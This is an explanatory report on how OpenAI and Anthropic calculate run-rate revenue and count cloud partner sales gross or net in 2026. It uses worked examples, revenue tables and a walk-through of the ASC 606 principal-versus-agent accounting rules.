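# How OpenAI and Anthropic calculate annualized revenue and count cloud partner sales

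## What the two companies sell and what was reported in March 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic are San Francisco companies that develop large language models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Former OpenAI researchers led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, in 2021. Both grew very large as private companies, which do not have to publish their accounts, so for years outsiders judged their size mostly by run rate, also called annualized revenue. A run rate takes sales from a recent period of about a month and multiplies them to estimate a full year.

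In March 2026 The Information, a technology news site, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $25 billion and Anthropic's at about $19 billion. It also reported that the companies calculate these figures in much the same way, except when Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell the companies' models to their own cloud customers. Anthropic counts everything the customer pays, while OpenAI counts only its own share. US accounting rules allow both methods, but the two figures are not quite comparable, and the difference makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI.

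### How the money comes in

The most familiar source of income is subscriptions. A person, or an employer buying for its staff, pays a fixed monthly charge for a plan such as ChatGPT Plus or Claude Pro. Because the charge doesn't depend on how much the subscriber uses the service, the company can predict next month's subscription revenue fairly well.

Developers and businesses can also buy direct access to the models. Their software sends text to a model and gets text back, and the AI company charges for the amount of text, usually per token (a fragment of text, often a short word or a piece of a longer one). These consumption fees rise and fall with use. For example, a firm might use an AI agent, a program that works through a long task step by step, to check its code every night. The firm pays for everything the agent reads and writes, and stops paying if it switches the agent off.

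Anthropic relies heavily on such customers. Rolfes, interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, put businesses at roughly 80% of its revenue and called that revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that more than 1,900 of these customers had each brought in over $1 million in the twelve months to the end of September 2026, and about 250 had each brought in over $10 million. A few hundred companies running more or fewer agents can therefore noticeably change a month's sales, and a run rate magnifies that change.

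The remaining way to buy the models is through a cloud partner. Large companies often already rent their computing from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all three sell AI models alongside it. A bank, for example, can use Claude through its Amazon account and pay for it on its Amazon bill. Amazon keeps a share of the money and Anthropic gets the rest. All three cloud companies resell Claude (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic and are its largest suppliers of computing power. For OpenAI, the partner that matters in the March reports is Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure.

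Customers who buy through a cloud provider get essentially the same product and usually pay the same kind of metered fee, but they pay it to the cloud provider. This makes cloud sales easy to overlook in a headline figure, and it is why the accounting treatment makes such a difference.

### Reported revenue, run rate and one $100 sale

Reported revenue is revenue for a past quarter or year under US accounting rules, known as GAAP (generally accepted accounting principles). A run rate is the revenue a company would bring in over a year if every month were like the last one. It is neither what the company earned over a year nor a forecast of what it will earn.

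A company's run rate would match its annual revenue if sales were flat, but the two differ widely when sales grow as fast as Anthropic's. Reuters put Anthropic's run rate at roughly $9 billion after its growth in 2025. Rijo found in the company's listing documents that its reported revenue for all of 2025 was $4.585 billion, about half as much. Both numbers can be right, because the run rate reflects the pace of sales at the end of that growth, while annual revenue adds up twelve months, most of which had much lower sales.

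GAAP does not define a run rate. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, an attempt to reconstruct the company's finances before it published them, notes that companies usually annualize recent revenue but sometimes annualize recent bookings (signed contracts). Two companies can therefore use the term for different measures, and a reader can't tell which from the headline.

Reported revenue and run rate also depend on how much of the customer's payment an AI company counts when another company makes the sale. For example, a business might spend $100 on an AI company's model through a cloud partner whose contract lets it keep $30 (a hypothetical share). On a gross basis, the AI company counts the full $100 as revenue and records the partner's $30 as an expense. On a net basis, it counts only the $70 it receives and does not record the $30 at all.

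The AI company is left with $70 under either method, and if serving the customer costs $50, it makes $20. But gross revenue is 43% higher than net revenue on the same sale, and the profit margin is lower, because $20 is 20% of $100 but nearly 29% of $70. An investor who values companies at a multiple of their sales would pay more for the same business if it reported gross revenue.

Recording cloud partner sales gross or net also changes the run rate. If $100 of these sales comes in over four weeks, the gross basis adds $1,300 to the annual figure and the net basis adds $910. Under accounting rules, the basis depends on which firm controls the service before the customer gets it, so a company can't simply pick the one that looks better.

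### What The Information reported

In the first of the two March reports, The Information wrote that OpenAI had passed $25 billion in annualized revenue by the end of February, up 17% from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025. Anthropic had recently passed $19 billion, double its level at the end of 2025 and 36% above its level two weeks earlier. OpenAI's annualized revenue was therefore well over twice Anthropic's at the end of 2025 but about a third larger two months later.

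Augment notes that Anthropic announced a run rate of $14 billion when it raised money from investors in February. The reported 36% growth in two weeks probably starts from that figure, because $14 billion plus 36% is almost exactly $19 billion. The two weeks may only be the time between the two disclosures. If the $14 billion figure was already a little old when Anthropic published it, the growth took longer, though it would still be extraordinary.

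According to the second report, from The Information, OpenAI calculates its run rate by multiplying its total revenue for a recent four-week period by 13, to cover 52 weeks. A run rate of $25 billion therefore means roughly $1.9 billion of actual sales in four weeks. Anthropic does nearly the same but multiplies a month of subscription revenue by 12, according to a summary of the report in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews later described the same two-part method, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted on his blog at the end of May. This provides some corroboration, but Kwok also relied on an unnamed source, possibly the same person.

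Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud partners differently. According to The Decoder, Anthropic uses the gross basis, booking all its sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its own revenue and listing what those companies keep under sales and marketing costs. OpenAI uses the net basis, counting only its 20% cut of what Microsoft sells on Azure. In line with these methods, Anthropic regards itself as the main provider of the service, while OpenAI regards Microsoft as the main provider on Azure.

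There is a second 20% in OpenAI's arrangement, and it is easy to confuse with the first because the money flows the other way. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its own revenue, and it reports its revenue before taking that payment off. The $100 customer helps to keep the two apart (on the terms reported in March; OpenAI and Microsoft revised their contract in 2026):

- The customer buys from OpenAI directly. OpenAI counts $100 and owes Microsoft $20.
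- The customer buys OpenAI's models on Azure. Microsoft collects the $100 and OpenAI counts $20.
- The customer buys Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic counts $100 and treats the partner's share as a cost.

OpenAI and Anthropic both report direct sales gross. They differ only on cloud sales, which Anthropic reports gross and OpenAI reports net. The same cloud purchase adds five times as much to Anthropic's revenue as to OpenAI's. Part of that difference comes from OpenAI's deal with Microsoft and would remain under any accounting method, because on these terms OpenAI receives only $20 from the Azure customer.

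This difference makes the $6 billion gap between the two run rates look smaller than it would if both companies used the same method. Putting both on a net basis would lower Anthropic's $19 billion, and putting both on a gross basis would raise OpenAI's $25 billion. The Decoder likewise concludes that Anthropic's revenue probably looks higher than it would under OpenAI's method. The size of the effect cannot be calculated from the March figures because they do not separate cloud sales from other revenue.

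### How far to trust the March figures

All of this came from unnamed people with knowledge of the companies' finances. One person familiar with the $25 billion figure gave it to The Information, and a second person confirmed the $21.4 billion figure for the end of 2025. A person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's finances described the company's method to The Information. Reuters repeated the $25 billion figure but could not verify it, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

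Anthropic's figure can now be roughly checked against its revenue for the first quarter of 2026. That revenue was reported as $4.731 billion, according to Rijo, and four times that is $18.9 billion. February is the middle of the quarter, so if sales rose fairly evenly from January to March, a run rate based on February should be close to $18.9 billion, and it is. The match suggests that The Information's source was well informed. It doesn't show whether the gross basis is the right one, since Anthropic would have used it for both numbers. No such check exists for OpenAI.

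The second report also said that if the trends held, Anthropic might catch up with OpenAI "over the next year or so". By May, Anthropic was announcing a run rate above $47 billion, according to Augment, nearly double OpenAI's February figure. OpenAI had presumably grown since then, and the difference in how the companies count cloud sales also makes Anthropic's figure look larger by comparison. Even so, the counting method mattered more than it had in March, when OpenAI led on either basis.

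### Where the two companies stand in December 2026

Both companies took their first formal step towards the stock market in June. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Confidential submission lets the SEC begin its review before the company's figures become public. OpenAI announced its own confidential filing on 8 June, writing, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). It added that it had not decided on timing and that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company.

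Anthropic went ahead and published its S-1 on 26 October, followed by an amended version with third-quarter results on 2 November. Rijo reports that revenue for the three months to the end of September was $16.956 billion, against $1.382 billion a year earlier. The amended filing had a separate line for "Run-Rate Revenue" but left it blank. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the figure as $81 billion in a later filing.

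Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November under the symbol ANT. They closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price of $83, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. SpaceX had set the previous record of $75 billion in June.

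When OpenAI announced its confidential IPO filing in June, it had not publicly disclosed how much money it was making (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). News coverage up to early December shows no public S-1 from the company. Comparisons of the two companies can therefore use published accounts for Anthropic, but still depend on what OpenAI and unnamed insiders disclose for OpenAI.

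## How four weeks of sales become an annual figure

### The two formulas

OpenAI's method, as The Information described it in March, comes down to one multiplication:

> OpenAI's run rate = 13 × total revenue over four weeks

Anthropic defined its run rate in the second amendment to its S-1, which the SEC accepted on 10 November 2026. According to Ehsan, the company multiplies the consumption fees of the trailing 28 days by 13, then adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12:

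> Anthropic's run rate = 13 × consumption fees over the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription fees

The filing confirms the account that Willison quoted in May. OpenAI's formula still depends on one unnamed person.

The multipliers differ because a year contains 12 months but 13 periods of 28 days. Someone on a $20 monthly plan pays 12 times a year, or $240. Multiplying the $20 by 13 would give $260, which includes a payment the subscriber never makes. Metered use has the opposite problem. A business that spends $1,000 on tokens every 28 days spends about $13,000 a year, and multiplying by 12 would cover only 336 days and come out about 8% too low. (Thirteen periods make 364 days, so even the right multiplier misses a day.)

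A customer may pay both kinds of fee. If a company has fifty $20 plans for its staff and its software used $10,000 worth of tokens in the last 28 days, the plans add $12,000 to Anthropic's run rate and the tokens add $130,000, for a total of $142,000.

Both companies count in weeks, probably because every 28-day period has exactly 20 weekdays, while the number in a calendar month varies. July 2026 had 23 weekdays and August had 21, so a business that used Claude equally on every weekday and never at weekends would have spent almost 10% more in July than in August.

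OpenAI's single multiplier of 13 also works for subscriptions if the company spreads each fee over the days it covers. A $20 monthly plan then brings in about $18.41 per 28 days, which annualizes to $239. If OpenAI counted payments on the day they arrived, the result could be too high. Every monthly subscriber paid once in the 28 days of February 2026, for example, and 13 times $20 is $260. The reported $25 billion run rate dates from the end of that month. But the formula starts from revenue, which accountants normally spread over the period of service, so any error of this kind is probably small.

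### Whether OpenAI multiplies by 12 or by 13

A run rate of $25 billion divided by 13 gives $1.92 billion of sales in four weeks, or about $481 million a week.

One early account of The Information's reporting gives a different multiplier. According to GMT8 Press' *OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap* (2026), OpenAI multiplies the past four weeks of income by 12. Both accounts give the run rate as $25 billion, so a multiplier of 12 implies four-week sales of $2.08 billion, about $160 million more than the $1.92 billion implied by the other multiplier. Multiplying $1.92 billion by 12 would give a run rate of only $23.1 billion.

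Multiplying by 13 has much better support than multiplying by 12. The Information published the 13 directly and explained that 13 four-week periods make a full year. The GMT8 Press account is second-hand and appears to be a translation, since it says Anthropic sells models for "encoding tasks," where the original presumably said coding. Twelve four-week periods also cover only 48 weeks, which would be an odd basis for an annual figure. The 12 could easily have come from treating four weeks as a month, because many startups do multiply a month's revenue by 12. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story, says run rates are often calculated this way. It's also possible that The Information's first report used 12 and its later article corrected it.

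GMT8 Press also reported that OpenAI's run rate would have been about $30 billion if the company had used only its best recent week. That implies sales of about $577 million that week, 20% above the four-week average. If the week was one of the four, the other three averaged $449 million, which would give a run rate of about $23 billion, almost $7 billion lower. A week can be unusually good because sales are growing or because several large customers happened to spend a lot in it. Using a longer period at least reduces the second effect.

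### Why growth pushes a run rate above reported revenue

Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four also gives an annual figure. For a growing company, this figure will be lower than the run rate at the end of that quarter, because average weekly sales are higher in the last four weeks than in the quarter as a whole.

Anthropic's reported revenue rose 46.7%, from $11.555 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.956 billion in the third. Suppose a company grows steadily at that rate and sells $100 million in the first week of a 13-week quarter. Its sales grow about 3% a week, since 1.467 to the power of 1/13 is 1.0299.

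- The company sells $1,561 million over the 13 weeks. Four times that is $6,244 million.
- It sells $545.4 million in the last four weeks. Thirteen times that is $7,090 million.

The run rate is higher by 7,090 ÷ 6,244 = 1.136, or roughly 14%. In general, if sales grow by a factor of *q* each week, the ratio is

> 13 × (q⁹ + q¹⁰ + q¹¹ + q¹²) ÷ [4 × (1 + q + q² + … + q¹²)]

The middle of the quarter is week 7, and the middle of its last four weeks falls between weeks 11 and 12, about four and a half weeks later. At 3% growth a week, sales rise about 14% in that time, which is roughly the gap between an annual figure based on the last four weeks and one based on the whole quarter. At the pace of Anthropic's growth between the first and second quarters of 2026, when revenue rose 144%, the gap would be about 32%.

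We can test this simple model on the end of 2025. Anthropic's revenue for that year was $4.585 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts first-half revenue at $1.16 billion. Third-quarter revenue was $1.382 billion, which leaves about $2.04 billion for the fourth quarter. That was 48% more than the third quarter, almost the same growth as in the example. Four times $2.04 billion is $8.2 billion, and adding 14% gives $9.3 billion, close to the run rate of roughly $9 billion given by Reuters.

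The 14% adjustment is less accurate for September 2026. Four times the third quarter's revenue is $67.8 billion, and adding 14% gives about $77 billion, or about $76 billion after correcting for the quarter having 92 days instead of 91. But Ehsan calculated that Anthropic's run rate on 30 September was about $71 billion, only 5% above the annualized quarter. That small gap suggests sales grew by about 1% a week during the quarter. If so, much of the 46.7% increase came from fast growth in May and June, which had lifted sales well above the second-quarter average before July.

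Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also judged that the company's growth had slowed in the third quarter. He blamed a period when its models compared poorly with competitors', and mentioned claims that customers use less AI at that time of year. The seasonal explanation doesn't fit the small gap between the run rate and the quarterly figure very well. If customers had been on holiday in July and August, their return in September would have concentrated sales at the end of the quarter and widened that gap. Still, Ehsan doesn't show how the $71 billion was calculated, and an error of a few billion would change the gap considerably.

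Anthropic itself gave the figure of about $81 billion for 31 October. That is 14% above the 30 September estimate, or about 3% growth a week. Growth therefore seems to have sped up sharply in October, as Mowshowitz had expected for the fourth quarter. The October run rate is about $13 billion above the annualized third quarter. Roughly $3 billion of that difference comes from measuring at the end of September instead of over the whole quarter, and the other $10 billion comes from growth in October.

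### Run rates and revenue through 2026

The table compares the run rates with reported revenue, with four times each quarter's revenue in brackets. All figures are in billions of dollars. Anthropic's figures include the full price of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI's generally do not.

| Period | Anthropic's run rate | Anthropic's revenue (× 4) | OpenAI's run rate | OpenAI's revenue (× 4) |
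|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | about 9 (end of year) | about 2.04 (8.2) | 21.4 (end of year) | — |
| January–March 2026 | 14 (announced in February); over 19 (end of February) | 4.731 (18.9) | over 25 (end of February) | — |
| April–June 2026 | 30 (April); over 47 (May) | 11.555 (46.2) | — | 6.7 (26.8) |
| July–September 2026 | over 65 (July); about 71 (30 September) | 16.956 (67.8) | over 40 (reported in August); almost 50 (September) | — |
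| October–December 2026 | about 81 (31 October) | not yet reported | about 50 (end of November) | not yet reported |

Anthropic announced several of these run rates itself, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists them. The $65 billion figure came from the press. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) took it from a Bloomberg report in August, and KSL dates the figure to July.

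Anthropic's run rates have been broadly consistent with its accounts. The May figure was just over $47 billion, and four times that quarter's revenue was $46.2 billion. The February figure was similarly close. The July and September figures fall on either side of $67.8 billion, as they should. The announced figures don't seem to have relied much on unusually good weeks, which a reader could reasonably have suspected before Anthropic published its accounts.

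OpenAI's figures are harder to check. Even the starting point for 2026 varies slightly, from $20 billion in KSL to $21.4 billion in The Information's report. Four times OpenAI's second-quarter revenue is $26.8 billion, barely above the February run rate, but in August Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report of a run rate above $40 billion. Sales may have risen by half in about three months. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's enterprise sales had more than doubled since July, which supports rapid growth at least after that. Or the $40 billion may have included sales that the quarterly figure left out. Fortune warned that OpenAI's run rate might not be calculated in the same way as Anthropic's.

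At the end of September, Mills reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that OpenAI had counted partner sales in Anthropic's way for investors who wanted a direct comparison. The table therefore uses the figure of almost $50 billion.

A second $70 billion figure comes from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, which relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expects its run rate to reach that level by the end of the year. This is a forecast of a run rate, so even if it comes true, OpenAI will not have earned $70 billion in 2026. Anthropic's reported year-end target of $100 billion, which KSL mentions, is also a run-rate forecast. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*, which relies on the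 Wall Street Journal, puts OpenAI's run rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, largely unchanged in two months. If the forecast uses the same counting method, sales would have to grow about 40% in December to meet it.

### What can distort a 28-day sample

Anthropic warns in the S-1 amendment that its run rate does not replace reported revenue, is not a forecast, and has not been independently verified. According to Ehsan, the company also warns that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

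Holidays are one of the problems it names. Suppose business customers halve their use of Claude in the last week of December. Over a year, this costs Anthropic about 1% of its consumption fees. But that week makes up a quarter of the 28-day period, so the consumption part of the run rate at the end of December falls by 12.5%. Conversely, a period without holidays can make the year look better than it will be. These effects can distort a comparison between October and December run rates.

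The figure can also include sales to customers whom Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies. If the company closes such an account, the income stops, but the run rate already includes 13 times the account's last 28 days of sales. Ehsan does not estimate how much revenue this involves. It would matter most if a few rule-breaking customers were spending heavily.

A temporary mistake can also distort a figure based on a short sample, as may have happened with OpenAI's figure for the end of November. When the company launched GPT-6.2 on 17 November, use of the new models accidentally counted for too little against most users' limits. An OpenAI employee, Tibo Sottiaux, announced the correction on 25 November. As Ammon News points out, users who reach their limits sooner may have to buy extra credits or a more expensive plan. The mistake may therefore have reduced those sales for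 about a week of the period that a run rate for the end of November would cover. It didn't affect basic subscription fees, and there is no public estimate of the lost sales, so it may explain little of the flat result. Thanksgiving also fell in those four weeks.

A single customer can also affect the run rate. In May, Willison (2026) repeated an Axios story about a company that forgot to set usage limits on its employees' Claude licences and spent half a billion dollars in one month. The story comes from an unnamed consultant and may be exaggerated. But if Anthropic did collect that much, the mistake added about $6 billion to its run rate, an eighth of the $47 billion it announced that month. The customer presumably set limits afterwards, so its spending probably didn't continue at that rate.

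### Why "recurring" is a misleading word

Journalists often call these figures "annual recurring revenue", or ARR, as Mills did in September. The term is commonly used for software sold by subscription. A business that subscribes to accounting software for a year, for example, owes the fee whether or not its staff use it, and most such customers renew. The seller can therefore get a decent estimate of next year's income from them by adding up its current contracts.

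Consumption fees offer no such assurance, because a customer can switch to a competitor's model or rewrite its software to use fewer tokens, which lowers its bill the same day. Rolfes told Morningstar that he expects Anthropic's subscriptions to disappear as the company moves towards charging for use. If he's right, the part of the run rate that most resembles traditional recurring revenue will shrink.

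So far, though, customers have kept buying more. Sacra, a research firm, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%. This measure compares what a group of existing customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, including those who have left. At 900%, the group's spending rose about ninefold. Few software companies could come close to that, even with binding contracts. But the figure comes from a year of extraordinary growth in the use of AI agents, so it is of little use in predicting how customers would behave if a rival offered a better model at half the price.

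Losing a few large customers would also lower the run rate. Sacra reports that customers outside the largest five generated 79% of third-quarter revenue, so the top five generated 21%, or about $3.6 billion. That averages around $700 million each for the quarter, so losing one average top-five customer would cut the run rate by almost $3 billion.

Anthropic multiplies a monthly subscription fee by 12, but that revenue isn't very secure either, because the subscriber can usually cancel after one month. In the summer of 2025, the newsletter Where's Your Ed At called annualized recurring revenue "one of the most regularly-abused statistics in the startup world". It argued that one month's sales don't account for customers who will cancel or for seasons when people use the product less, such as the summer, when students may drop ChatGPT. It also objected that companies define the term differently,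 and that headlines lead readers to believe the money has already come in.

The newsletter's main evidence was two reports, days apart, that put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $12 billion and then $13 billion. It concluded that OpenAI was probably not using the standard method and might be multiplying the payments of everyone subscribed on a particular day. This is possible, but the evidence is weak because the lower figure may have been a few weeks old. The newsletter itself estimated that OpenAI's revenue was growing by more than 9% a month, fast enough to go from $12 billion to $13 billion in less than a month.

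The newsletter's own calculations suggest that run rates are fairly good evidence of past sales. Working backwards from the leaked figures, it estimated that Anthropic had made around $1.5 billion in revenue from January to July 2025. The S-1 later showed $1.16 billion for the first half and $1.382 billion for the third quarter, so the true total was probably close to that estimate. The newsletter's forecast, however, was badly wrong. It dismissed the idea that Anthropic might reach a run rate of $9 billion by the end of the year, and Anthropic reached roughly that level.

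"Run rate" is the better term, because it makes no promise that the sales will recur.

### The case for using a run rate anyway

Mills argues that stock market investors will prefer actual revenue, and that annualized figures suit early-stage startups much better. This is clearly right for most listed companies. If a company's sales grow 8% a year, last year's revenue is a good guide to its present size, and there is little reason to use a less carefully defined annualized figure instead.

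Anthropic has grown too fast for its last twelve months of revenue to show its current sales rate. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), its quarterly revenue rose from $197 million to about $16.9 billion in seven quarters. Sacra's figures imply that it took in about $35 billion over the twelve months to 30 September 2026, and the quarterly results give the same total. Nearly half of that came in the final three months. A supplier who used the $35 billion figure to decide how much computing power Anthropic could afford at the end of September would have been badly misled, because the company was then selling at a rate of about $70 billion a year.

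The gap between run rate and annual revenue is smaller for a company that grows more slowly. Hwang, summarizing The Information's March report for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, wrote that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about three times Anthropic's. That would make it roughly $14 billion, against a run rate of $21.4 billion at the end of the year. OpenAI's run rate was therefore about one and a half times its revenue for the year, while Anthropic's was about twice. As a result, OpenAI was about three times as large as Anthropic by 2025 revenue, but only a little over twice as large by year-end run rate.

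Multiplying the latest quarter's revenue by four is often a good compromise. The revenue comes from published accounts, and a three-month sample is less sensitive to holidays and billing errors. But the result can be out of date. When investors were deciding in November whether to buy Anthropic's shares, this method gave $67.8 billion, based on a quarter whose midpoint was in August. The October run rate of $81 billion was 19% higher and reflected much more recent sales.

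No version of the calculation shows how long the growth will last. Cape Fear Advisors estimated next year's revenue from the S-1 in several ways. It got about $82 billion by assuming the third quarter's slowdown would continue, and about $193 billion by using the slowest of eight growth rates measured from the filing. Anthropic would almost reach the lower figure if its sales stayed at their October level for a year, but its sales would have to average well over twice that level to reach the higher one. The difference matters because much of Anthropic's spending is already fixed. Tully counted $630 billion of computing agreements in the S-1, and the company cannot cancel 70% of them by value.

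## The accounting rule that decides who counts the whole sale

The rule is part of ASC 606, the US accounting standard for revenue from customers. Paragraphs 606-10-55-36 to 55-40 cover sales in which another firm helps to supply the customer. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the standard, gave these paragraphs their current form in 2016 (FASB, 2016). A company that controls a product or service before the customer gets it is a principal and reports the whole price as revenue. A company that only arranges for another firm to supply the customer is an agent and reports its fee or commission.

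FASB's worked examples for this passage cover sales such as airline tickets, restaurant vouchers and office maintenance. None involves AI, so accountants have to apply them by analogy to a language model running in a data centre.

### What the customer is buying

A company must first identify what the customer will receive, which FASB calls the "specified good or service". This can be a right to something that another firm will provide. In the airline example, a travel company buys seats in advance and resells them. It sells a ticket, which is a right to fly, and it controls that right even though it has no aircraft and doesn't control the flight itself.

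One contract can cover several separate services. Another of FASB's examples is a recruitment firm that interviews candidates itself and arranges for its client to license another company's database. The firm is a principal for the interviews and an agent for the database, although both are on the same invoice. Similarly, a cloud company could be a principal for the storage it sells to a bank and an agent for the AI model on the same bill.

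For cloud sales of AI models, this first step can largely determine which company is the principal. If the bank is buying the developer's model, the developer has a good claim to be the principal. If it's buying the cloud company's own AI service, which contains that model, the cloud company has the better claim.

### Who controls it first

The next step is to decide who controls the service before the customer gets it. Deloitte's *10.1 General Considerations* explains that control means being able to direct how something is used and obtain substantially all of its remaining benefits, and to stop others from doing so. A company that owns a product only briefly before it passes to the customer doesn't necessarily control it.

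FASB describes three ways a company can control a product or service even when another firm does much of the work. The company can acquire a product and pass it on, acquire the right to another firm's service and direct that firm to serve the customer, or combine another firm's product or service with its own to make something new.

FASB's airline tickets and restaurant vouchers show how fine the distinction can be. The travel company must pay for its tickets whether or not it can resell them, and it decides who gets them and at what price. It is a principal. The voucher company sells a $200 meal for $100 through its website and keeps 30% of what the customer pays. Each voucher comes into existence only when a customer buys it, so the company never has one that it could use or sell to someone else. It is an agent and reports $30. (Groupon, which sold vouchers of this kind, switched from gross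 to net reporting before its 2011 listing.)

### The three indicators

Because control can be hard to judge, FASB gives three indicators that a company is the principal:

- **Main responsibility.** The company is responsible to the customer for providing the service and for its quality.
- **Inventory risk.** The company buys the product, or commits to buying it, before it has a customer, or it has to bear the loss if the customer returns it.
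- **Freedom to set the price.** The company decides what the customer pays. This is weaker evidence, because an agent may also have some freedom over prices.

FASB removed two other indicators in 2016: whether a company was paid by commission, and whether it would lose money if the customer didn't pay. A cloud company's percentage cut and its responsibility for unpaid bills therefore matter less than one might expect.

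The indicators are also less decisive than they used to be. A FASB memo says the older guidance had no explicit principle, so companies often counted how many indicators supported each answer or gave them subjective weights. Now the indicators only help a company judge control. Deloitte notes they are not a checklist and cannot override that judgment, a point SEC accountant Jonathan Wiggins repeated at a 2021 conference.

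A company can therefore be a principal without meeting all three. In FASB's office maintenance example, a company signs up a customer before hiring a contractor to do the work, so it has little inventory risk. The company still reports the whole price as revenue because it can tell the contractor what to do, sets the price, and is responsible to the customer for the result.

### Why a model in someone else's data centre is a hard case

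A language model produces its answer when the customer asks for it, so there is no stock to hold. The closest equivalent may be a cloud company's promise to sell a certain amount. But according to Deloitte's *Accounting Considerations Related to SaaS Resellers’ Arrangements*, a reseller that promises to make up any shortfall in sales usually has something more like a variable commission than real inventory risk. (SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers use over the internet.) Whoever pays for the computer chips also risks having them sit idle when demand is low, but the customer is buying a service rather than the chips, so it is unclear how much this risk should count.

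Responsibility is also hard to assign, because one firm may own the model while another runs the computers and bills the customer. The IFRS Foundation's *Principal versus Agent*, a staff paper on software resellers under the international revenue standard, notes that deciding whether a company is a principal or an agent has been especially difficult for intangible goods and services.

One of Deloitte's examples is fairly close to a cloud sale. Company A sells a year's access to Company B's online software for $2 million, keeps 20% and passes on $1.6 million. A is only an agent, although it sets the price, collects the payment and must pay B even if the customer doesn't pay. The customer accepts B's terms of use, and B is responsible for any downtime. The subscription is worthless unless B keeps the service running all year, and A cannot make B do that.

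Company B runs its own software, but a cloud company may run the AI developer's model on the cloud company's machines. The customer then depends on continuing work by the cloud company, which also sends the bill. The developer is therefore not clearly the principal, even though the Company B example suggests it is.

The developer can reply that the cloud company is its contractor, like the firm that does the office maintenance. The cloud company can counter that the model is an ingredient in its own service. Both arguments have support in the standard, so much depends on which company can give the other instructions.

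In another of FASB's examples, a company designs a specialised machine for a customer and hires a manufacturer to build and deliver it. The company never handles the machine, but its contract stops the manufacturer from using it for anything else or sending it to another buyer, which supports the conclusion that the company controls the machine. A cloud company that may run a model only for purposes the developer allows, and must withdraw it on request, is in a similar position to the manufacturer. If the cloud company may build the model into any product and set its own terms, it is much harder to describe as a contractor.

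### Resellers and licensees

A cloud company may resell the developer's service, or it may build its own service on the developer's model under licence. Customers may hardly notice the difference, but it will greatly change the developer's accounts.

In PwC's example of the first arrangement, SoftwareCo sells its software through another company's online marketplace, which collects the money and keeps 20%. SoftwareCo sets the price, signs an agreement with each user and supports the software. Its customer is the user, so it reports $100 in revenue on a $100 sale and treats the marketplace's $20 as an expense.

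Under a licence, the developer's customer is the cloud company. If the royalty is 20% of the cloud company's sales, the developer reports $20 when an end user spends $100. The developer is a principal selling a licence, not an agent arranging a sale for someone else. The $20 is the full price of that licence, although reporting it looks like net reporting from outside.

The royalty still rises and falls with use. Under the standard, as reproduced in PwC's *US GAAP*, a licensor can't record a usage-based royalty until the use takes place, or until it has delivered what it promised, if that comes later. Heavier use through the cloud company in a given month therefore adds to the developer's run rate under either arrangement.

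Whether a developer has granted a licence depends partly on who can hold a copy of the model. FASB excludes some hosted software from its definition of a licence, and Deloitte's *8.9 Other Considerations in Step 5* classifies software as a service if the customer cannot take possession of it. A developer that answers every request from its own servers is therefore probably selling a service. One that gives the cloud company a copy to run may have granted a licence, or may have provided the copy only so that the cloud company can run the service on the developer's behalf.

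In another arrangement, between these two, a reseller takes control without a licence to make anything new. In PwC's example, a reseller finds the customers, sets the price and handles complaints, while ProductCo charges it an agreed amount for each order. The reseller is ProductCo's customer. If the end customer pays $100 and the reseller pays ProductCo $80, ProductCo reports $80 in revenue. SoftwareCo also keeps $80 from a $100 sale, but reports $100.

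Even a developer that is the principal may be unable to report the full price. A cloud company might sell the model bundled with storage and other services for a single price, and never tell the developer how much of that price was for the model. According to PwC, the developer should then report only what the cloud company pays it, rather than estimate the missing amount.

### One $100 sale in the accounts

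Suppose a customer spends $100 on a developer's model through a cloud partner, which keeps $20. The developer spends $50 running the model for this customer and has no other expenses.

A developer that reports the sale on a gross basis also has to decide where to record the partner's $20. It could go in cost of revenue, with the other direct costs of supplying customers, or in sales and marketing. The choice affects gross profit, which is revenue minus cost of revenue.

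| | Gross basis, partner's share in sales and marketing | Gross basis, partner's share in cost of revenue | Net basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $100 | $80 |
| Cost of revenue | $50 | $70 | $50 |
| Gross profit | $50 | $30 | $30 |
| Sales and marketing | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| Profit | $30 | $30 | $30 |
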